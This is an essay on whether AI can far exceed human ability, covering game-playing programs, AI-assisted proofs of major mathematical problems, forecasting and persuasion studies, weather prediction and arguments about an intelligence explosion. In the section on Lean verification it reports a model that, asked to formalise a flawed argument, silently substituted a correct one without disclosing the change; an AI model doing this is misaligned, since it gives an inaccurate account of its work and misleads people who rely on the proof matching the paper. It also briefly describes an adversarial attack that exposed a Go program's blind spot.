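### A game with a proven ceiling

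Performance at English draughts has a proven ceiling. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer showed that both sides can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, and worked out how. No opponent, however intelligent, could do better than draw with the resulting program, which Geller (2007), in *Checkmate for checkers*, called unbeatable.

How far AI can outdo people at a game depends heavily on the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can reach the ceiling of perfect play. In checkers, the best human was already close to it. When the program Chinook played the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994, they drew all six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In chess the ceiling is at least several hundred rating points above any human, and in Go nobody knows where it is.

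A program that plays draughts perfectly has reached a ceiling on the quality of its moves, but not necessarily on its results against people. As AI Impacts notes, a program that never loses might still draw with weak opponents it could have beaten. A program that used data on a particular player's usual mistakes could set traps and win more often.

### Skill without human examples

The first version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it practised against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, started with only the rules and played random moves at first. Its single neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of who will win.

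Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead through the most promising continuations. This search yields better move probabilities, π, than the network gave at first glance. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, z, as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part is large when the network misjudges who will win, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those the search found. DeepMind also added a small penalty to keep the network's numbers from growing too large. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better results to learn from, so it can improve without anyone having to know what a good move looks like.

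After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to none. After 40 days, it won the 89 games mentioned above against the Ke Jie version. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but it lost to the self-taught one. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, so the success didn't depend on tricks specific to one game.

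A Go program that trains by playing against itself can learn from every game, because one side always wins. This avoids a problem in reinforcement learning for language models, which learn nothing from a task when every attempt fails. The program's opponent also improves at the same rate, so practice is never much too easy or much too hard.

Superhuman programs can still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that would have beaten any professional in ordinary play. He used a trick that researchers had discovered by training another program to attack the Go program. The trick led to positions that had rarely come up when the Go program practised against itself.

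### From known answers to open problems

AI's high scores on FrontierMath can't show whether it is better than the best mathematicians, because mathematicians already know the answers. A perfect score would show that one system can do what specialists in many fields can collectively do. Problems believed to be unsolved are a better test, as long as nobody has already solved them.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the person who runs a website on Erdős problems didn't know about. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first had real success on a fairly famous problem in May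 2026. The problem was Erdős's unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Much bigger claims followed within six months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had settled whether, under the equations for the motion of fluids, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to the proof, it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

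NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, using roughly $6 million to $10 million of computing. Part of the achievement therefore came from the amount of labour, which was about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work if an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician.

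People were also close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the problem with AI tools, and mathematicians expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew about their approach, but OpenAI denies this. The result is good evidence that AI can work at the level of the best specialists, but weaker evidence that it can find things they could not.

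Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, is harder to explain that way. The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread and had been open since 1859. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

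Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge, working with Claude, chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, a person reached the same result at about the same time.

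OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, falls somewhere between these cases. Its model proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, the first half of another Millennium problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished this half by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second half and guesses that it is "pretty far off." If he is right, AI may be well ahead of people at carrying out a long, difficult research programme, but not necessarily at inventing one.

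The breadth of AI's results is easier to establish. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro setting. No human mathematician works across that many fields or that fast. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

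### What others had checked by December 2026

Most of these claims rest on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the problem people care about, so somebody has to do that separately.

For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists did so within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks on Alpöge's 17 million lines of code:

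- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

All of these programs would now have to miss a mistake for it to remain in the proof. Nobody has read the whole proof, though. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge hasn't released it.

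| Result | Announced in 2026 | What outsiders had checked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians broadly accept the result | Whether the written proof is correct |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Experts had read some of them, and about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs | Most of the others |
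| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean proof addresses the right problem | The written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Specialists certified both the statement and the proof | A human understanding of the argument |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | 20 November | Nothing conclusive | A file of numerical data needed for a key step |

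The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, because the institute considers a solution only two years after publication, once mathematicians generally accept it.

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a false argument for a true statement into Lean. The statement was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and the argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model replaced the argument with a correct one without disclosing the change.

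They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, the paper's proof needs information about four additional derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) to control a certain function, while the Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. One valid proof is enough for judging what AI can do, so the mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper.

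The 722 manuscripts should be treated with more caution. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that one had a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

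Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of OpenAI's math results to be right or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports his warning that, until others can run the model, people shouldn't trust OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Undisclosed human help would change the overall picture much more than errors in some of the papers would.

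### From games and proofs to other work

AlphaZero had exact rules, a clear result after every game and as many games as its computers could play. Mathematics has an equally exact check, but a system that proves theorems has no opponent to provide a steady supply of problems slightly beyond its ability. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generates some of its own problems, because a few of the questions it answered were so specific that they doubt anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Good problems generated by the model would partly replace an opponent, but Lean can only check whether a theorem is true, and Buzzard's reaction suggests that many true theorems are of little interest.

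Chess programs never became good at anything else, so their ratings don't indicate how well AI could do accountancy. A language model, by contrast, can both prove a theorem and draft a contract, but its skill may still be uneven across tasks. *Understanding AI* suggests that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Similarly, the agents whose research papers reviewers rejected in mid-2026 were excellent at engineering but poor at judging which ideas to pursue.

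AI's record in games and mathematics is therefore most relevant to programming, where tests can check much of the work. It is a weaker guide to jobs such as management, where nobody can replay a decision to see what else would have worked.

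## Tasks on which more intelligence may add little

A perfect draughts player cannot improve, and some professional work may leave almost as little room for improvement. For example, a manager can hire the best applicant on the available evidence and still see that person resign within a month. If chance and missing information cause most of the errors in a job, a far more intelligent system would make nearly as many errors as a good professional.

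### Irreducible uncertainty

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has a 30% chance. The best possible forecast is 30%, and its expected score is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

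More generally, if the chance is p and the forecaster says q:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term is the irreducible uncertainty, which is the same for everyone with the same information. The (q − p)² term is the forecaster's error, which better reasoning or calibration can shrink to zero. Someone who says 40% when the true probability is 30% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster with the same information.

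New information, by contrast, lowers the floor itself. Suppose a document shows that half of these 30% events have a 50% chance and the other half a 10% chance. The best expected scores are then 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17. Finding the document improves the expected score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting a ten-point error. Intelligence can also help find such information, by working out where to look or by noticing something in the public record that everyone else has missed.

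Nobody can observe p directly, so nobody knows how close the best forecasters are to the floor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be compared with each other. If people and AI get equal scores, they may both have reached the floor, or they may be making the same mistakes.

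### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people are already close to this floor on many important tasks. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think it can far outperform people, as it did in chess, on only a few real-world cognitive tasks.

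They think people are limited in chess mainly by speed, and that most jobs don't require long, fast calculations. People also use tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people with tools of their own. They suspect that on many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves.

They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

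In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two suggest that readers who became more sympathetic to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The view isn't about language models or any other particular kind of AI, and they accept that it can look almost tautological. A view that broad is hard to test with any one result, so these two narrow predictions are especially useful.

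### AI forecasters against the best people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as economic statistics. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). If the superforecasters had given the true probabilities, the model's would typically have been off by about 14 percentage points.

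By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results don't rule out a difference. On market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

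The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human performance fixed at one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range.

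On market questions, AI systems are also given the current market price and can repeat it as their forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect forecasters to fail to beat the market price if it were already near the floor on forecasting error.

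A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed company preprint, found almost no such information in language models' forecasts but much more in those of superforecasters, though it had data from only one round with human forecasters. If that is right, forecasts can improve on market prices in ways that language models had not yet managed.

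From January to May 2026, Metaculus had a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same 99 questions at the same time. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03. Metaculus saw no clear trend across the four tournaments up to then, so nearly all of the improvement appeared within a year.

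The professionals still did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, although when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants and questions that settle within about four months. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, treats such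 contests as exhibition matches, which can't prove that AI and human forecasters are equal.

The same forecaster says Preseen's system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. AI's advantage therefore comes partly from gathering more information, which lowers the minimum possible forecasting error, and not only from reasoning better about what everyone knows. He also thinks AI is some way from its own ceiling, because it still can't open some web pages that people can read.

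A team of people could find the same documents, but a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In practice, most organisations are choosing between an AI forecast and no careful forecast.

Some kinds of forecasting remain harder for AI. A conditional forecast estimates, for example, how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts still thought in November 2026 that the top superforecasters were better than AI at conditional questions. AI forecasts several years ahead are almost untested, because good AI forecasters haven't existed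 for long enough.

The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since it rules out only a clear lead for AI, and AI has roughly matched trained teams. But the bots' score rose by almost 19 points in a year, so the next few tournaments will be a much harder test. If the bots pull well ahead of the professionals, people were not near the floor. The best evidence yet that people were near it would be both teams staying level for years while AI improves at everything else.

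### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The effect is the change in their opinion compared with the change among people who chatted to an AI about something non-political.

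| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research and a choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
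| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Members of the public could win only £10, but the best persuaders in every other group had a chance at a prize of up to £1,000. Even so, the researchers estimated that each of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had a smaller effect than AI did on average.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted the conversation's effect very well. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed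 down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

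These experiments don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns people acting against their own interests. Participants lose nothing by changing an opinion on a survey, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to an earlier evaluation in which participants could give up £20 to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. For a proper test, researchers would have to try to talk people into something that harms them, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

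But the results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction. If skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI shouldn't beat world-class debaters by four or five points. Speed also mattered in an ordinary conversation, where they would not have expected it to. They could reply that the debaters lacked simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues turned off copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in facts they had prepared. Nobody has tested how much of the gap a good library of prepared answers would close.

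Extra intelligence may not help AI extend its lead much further by making more claims. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about four points. If the pattern continued, another tripling would add four more, but AI would have to write about 5,700 words in a 14-minute conversation. That is about 400 words a minute, and most adults can read only about 240, so the limit would then be how much the reader could take in.

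Choosing better arguments could still help. The experiments don't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. If the second explanation is right, a more intelligent system could find that argument sooner and make it in 50 words.

### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

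Weather is the best-measured case of a limit on prediction. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. If errors doubled every two days, halving the initial errors would add two days of useful forecasts, and better instruments could extend the forecast indefinitely.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements can extend weather forecasts only up to a limit, because errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storm systems. In the kind of turbulence he considered, each halving of the size of the smallest feature that instruments can measure adds only about 0.63 times as much forecast time as the halving before. If the next halving added two days, that halving and all later ones together would add only 2 / (1 − 0.63), or about 5.4 days.

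The usual estimate is that weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. Useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead in 2019, when a team led by the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang calculated that measuring the starting conditions ten times as accurately would extend them by up to five days.

AI has improved forecasts within that limit. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute and beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor, GenCast, which gives probabilities, beat the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures up to 15 days ahead. Its more accurate predictions of tropical cyclone paths were equivalent to about 12 hours of extra warning. Both models start from nearly the same measurements as conventional forecasts, so their better results show that the older methods were not making full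 use of those measurements.

Recent work suggests that the limit itself may be further away. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington reported in 2025 that GraphCast could make useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead if it started from slightly adjusted conditions. They found those adjustments by working backwards from the weather that followed, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. Some of the adjustments also corrected GraphCast's own faults, because the same starting conditions reduced a different AI model's errors by at most 21%, compared with 86% for GraphCast at ten days.

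A more basic doubt is whether AI weather models reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors on which Lorenz's argument rests. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another model didn't, and a model without that growth would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Until somebody makes such forecasts in advance, two weeks remains the better estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather on a particular day. Averages are easier to predict, and forecasters can often tell months ahead that a winter is likely to be mild.

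### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* applies an idea from economics to intelligence. A farm with plenty of workers but too little land gains little from another worker. Similarly, Amodei suggests asking how much a task would gain from more intelligence, and what would limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

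Most of these limits apply in biology. Cells take a fixed time to grow, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of experiments and trials. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the total only to eight years.

AI could help drug development far more by choosing better candidates than by thinking faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough that one in three succeeded, trials with the same hospitals and patients could yield more than three times as many successful drugs.

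Stronger drugs would also need smaller trials. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16 / d² patients per group, where d is the drug's effect relative to the normal variation between patients. A drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one with an effect of 0.4 needs 100. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and he notes how quickly regulators approved the Covid vaccines.

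He therefore expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, for example through better laboratory methods that need fewer experiments. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. As the head of an AI company, he has a reason to be optimistic, but even he does not expect AI to solve biology overnight, because he accepts that the obstacles are real.

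Narayanan and Kapoor name many of the same obstacles but expect slower progress. They argue that new knowledge in medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and that societies won't and shouldn't allow those to expand rapidly. They compare AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes. They and Amodei disagree mostly about how many experiments better thinking can replace. Simulating a living cell accurately enough to skip animal tests would support Amodei's view. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be supported if AI-designed drugs kept failing at the usual rate for years.

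Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing, for example.

### How much room experts leave

Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, examines the same question using research on human expertise. Sotala divides skilled thinking into pattern recognition and mental simulation. For example, a fire commander recognises a type of fire from experience, then imagines how a plan would play out before giving the order.

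Experts rely on learned patterns and mental simulation, and both are limited by human abilities rather than by the task. Learning the patterns takes years of practice, and each expert sees only as many cases as fit into one career. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders and other experts, found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three moving parts and six steps. A system with more memory could learn from far more cases and follow a plan through many more steps. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

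Differences between people also suggest that ordinary professionals have room to improve. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. If so, regular forecasters were far from the best accuracy possible. The study can't show how much better than the superforecasters it is possible to do.

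Sotala's argument is weakest where experience teaches little. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough and they find out whether they were right. More memory doesn't help much with a decision whose results are unrecorded or mostly luck. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns about superintelligence, acknowledges that abilities can run into bottlenecks but argues there is no reason for those bottlenecks to lie close to the human range. That is a fair reply to a claim about all tasks, but somebody still has to measure where the limit is for any particular task.

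### Which kinds of office work have a low ceiling

Work that depends on predicting single events is most like geopolitical forecasting. An investor choosing heavily traded shares, a bank deciding on one loan and a manager hiring one person all face outcomes that depend largely on chance. AI may do this work more cheaply and read more before deciding, but its decisions will probably be only a little better than a careful team's.

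Fundraising and sales by text look more like the persuasion experiments, where AI's speed gives it a clear advantage as long as the customer keeps reading. Drug development and public policy design resemble biology as Amodei describes it, since better ideas help a great deal but people still have to wait for the results. Programming and chip design have far more room for improvement above the human level, because programs can keep getting faster and tests can show that they work.

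A single job often includes some tasks that gain much more from intelligence than others. An accountant who plans a company's taxes can gain from searching thousands of legal arrangements that no person has time to compare, although some problems have too many combinations for a computer to search them all. More intelligence would help the same accountant much less in judging whether a struggling firm will survive the year, because the answer may depend on whether one large customer pays its bill.

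The tasks on which extra intelligence adds least may be among the earlier ones that AI can do as well as anyone, provided it can get the information that people doing them have. If good accountants already judge struggling firms almost as well as possible, for example, AI only has to reach their level to replace their judgement.

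## Arguments for and against minds far more capable than ours

Limits on single tasks, such as forecasting an election, don't settle whether a mind could be far more capable than ours at most tasks at once. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about this decades before language models existed, and most of their arguments don't depend on how the AI is built.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

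The best-known argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into explicit premises, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels:

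- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also assumes that no war, ban or other obstacle stops people or machines from using their abilities.

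Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should produce it faster. Someone could object that a non-physical mind affects what the brain does, or that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Human-level AI looks much more plausible now than in 2010, since language models already do some professional work.

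Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because once the simulation is accurate, making it more accurate produces the same mind. Chalmers has more hope for machine learning and artificial evolution, since engineers can usually improve an algorithm and run it for longer.

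This step fails if people already have the highest possible intelligence, or if our ability to build intelligent systems happens to stop at our own level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. A newer form of the objection is that language models can only copy human concepts. Training by pure imitation may not be an extendible method, but training by practice with automatic checks probably is.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh is less confident about this step. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that skill at a task is different from skill at improving how one learns. For example, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that didn't help them improve deep learning, which engineers had to do. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better learners in general.

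Walsh's description fitted the AI of 2016 better than today's, since AI companies now use their models for a growing share of their research. But the distinction still matters, because improving a learning algorithm requires judging which ideas to pursue. The AI agents whose papers reviewers rejected in mid-2026 could run hundreds of experiments but were poor at this.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis fails if the gains shrink from one generation to the next, or if more intelligent systems aren't much better designers.

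The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers and Walsh point out that steady percentage growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On some scales, such as chess ratings, "10% better" has no clear meaning. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures on which a hundredfold increase would be what people ordinarily call far greater intelligence.

If the proportionality thesis is false, AI++ could still arrive more slowly if engineers kept improving AI as they do now. Walsh himself predicted superhuman AI, and thought that we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

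Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle within AI research. But he thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or AI systems chose to prevent it. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Amodei and Lifland think US companies could slow down alone for only a limited time, because of the same concern about China.

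### Why evolution is unlikely to have stopped at the limit

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists some of the specific limits the brain places on human thinking and compares them with those of computers.

| Constraint | Human brain | Artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Switching speed | At most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion times a second |
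| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Power | About 20 watts | As much as the owner can supply |
| Working life | Tires within hours and declines over decades | Owners can replace worn parts |

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. In principle, parts of a machine in different cities could therefore exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain do.

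None of these figures measures intelligence directly. Computer switches were already millions of times faster than neurons when computers could barely recognise a cat. But Carlsmith's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a system without the brain's limits could learn and reason much better than people. He also points to differences in ability among people and between species, which suggest that minds can vary a great deal.

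The factors that limited human intelligence have nothing to do with the highest intelligence possible. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, and natural selection favors having more surviving children rather than intelligence for its own sake. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence with humans.

The chance that the ceiling is near the human level depends on how high it could be. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that starts at an ordinary professional's level. If the range is ten times as wide as the gap between that professional and the best one, the ceiling has a 10% chance of falling within the gap. If the range is only twice as wide, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows how wide the range is, and anyone who assumes it is very wide has already assumed most of the conclusion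 that the ceiling is far above the human level.

Walsh similarly sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, but also little reason to think that the limit must be far above us. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would deduce from physics. For example, the relationship between primates' brain size and the size of their social groups suggests that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. General intelligence might have a similar limit.

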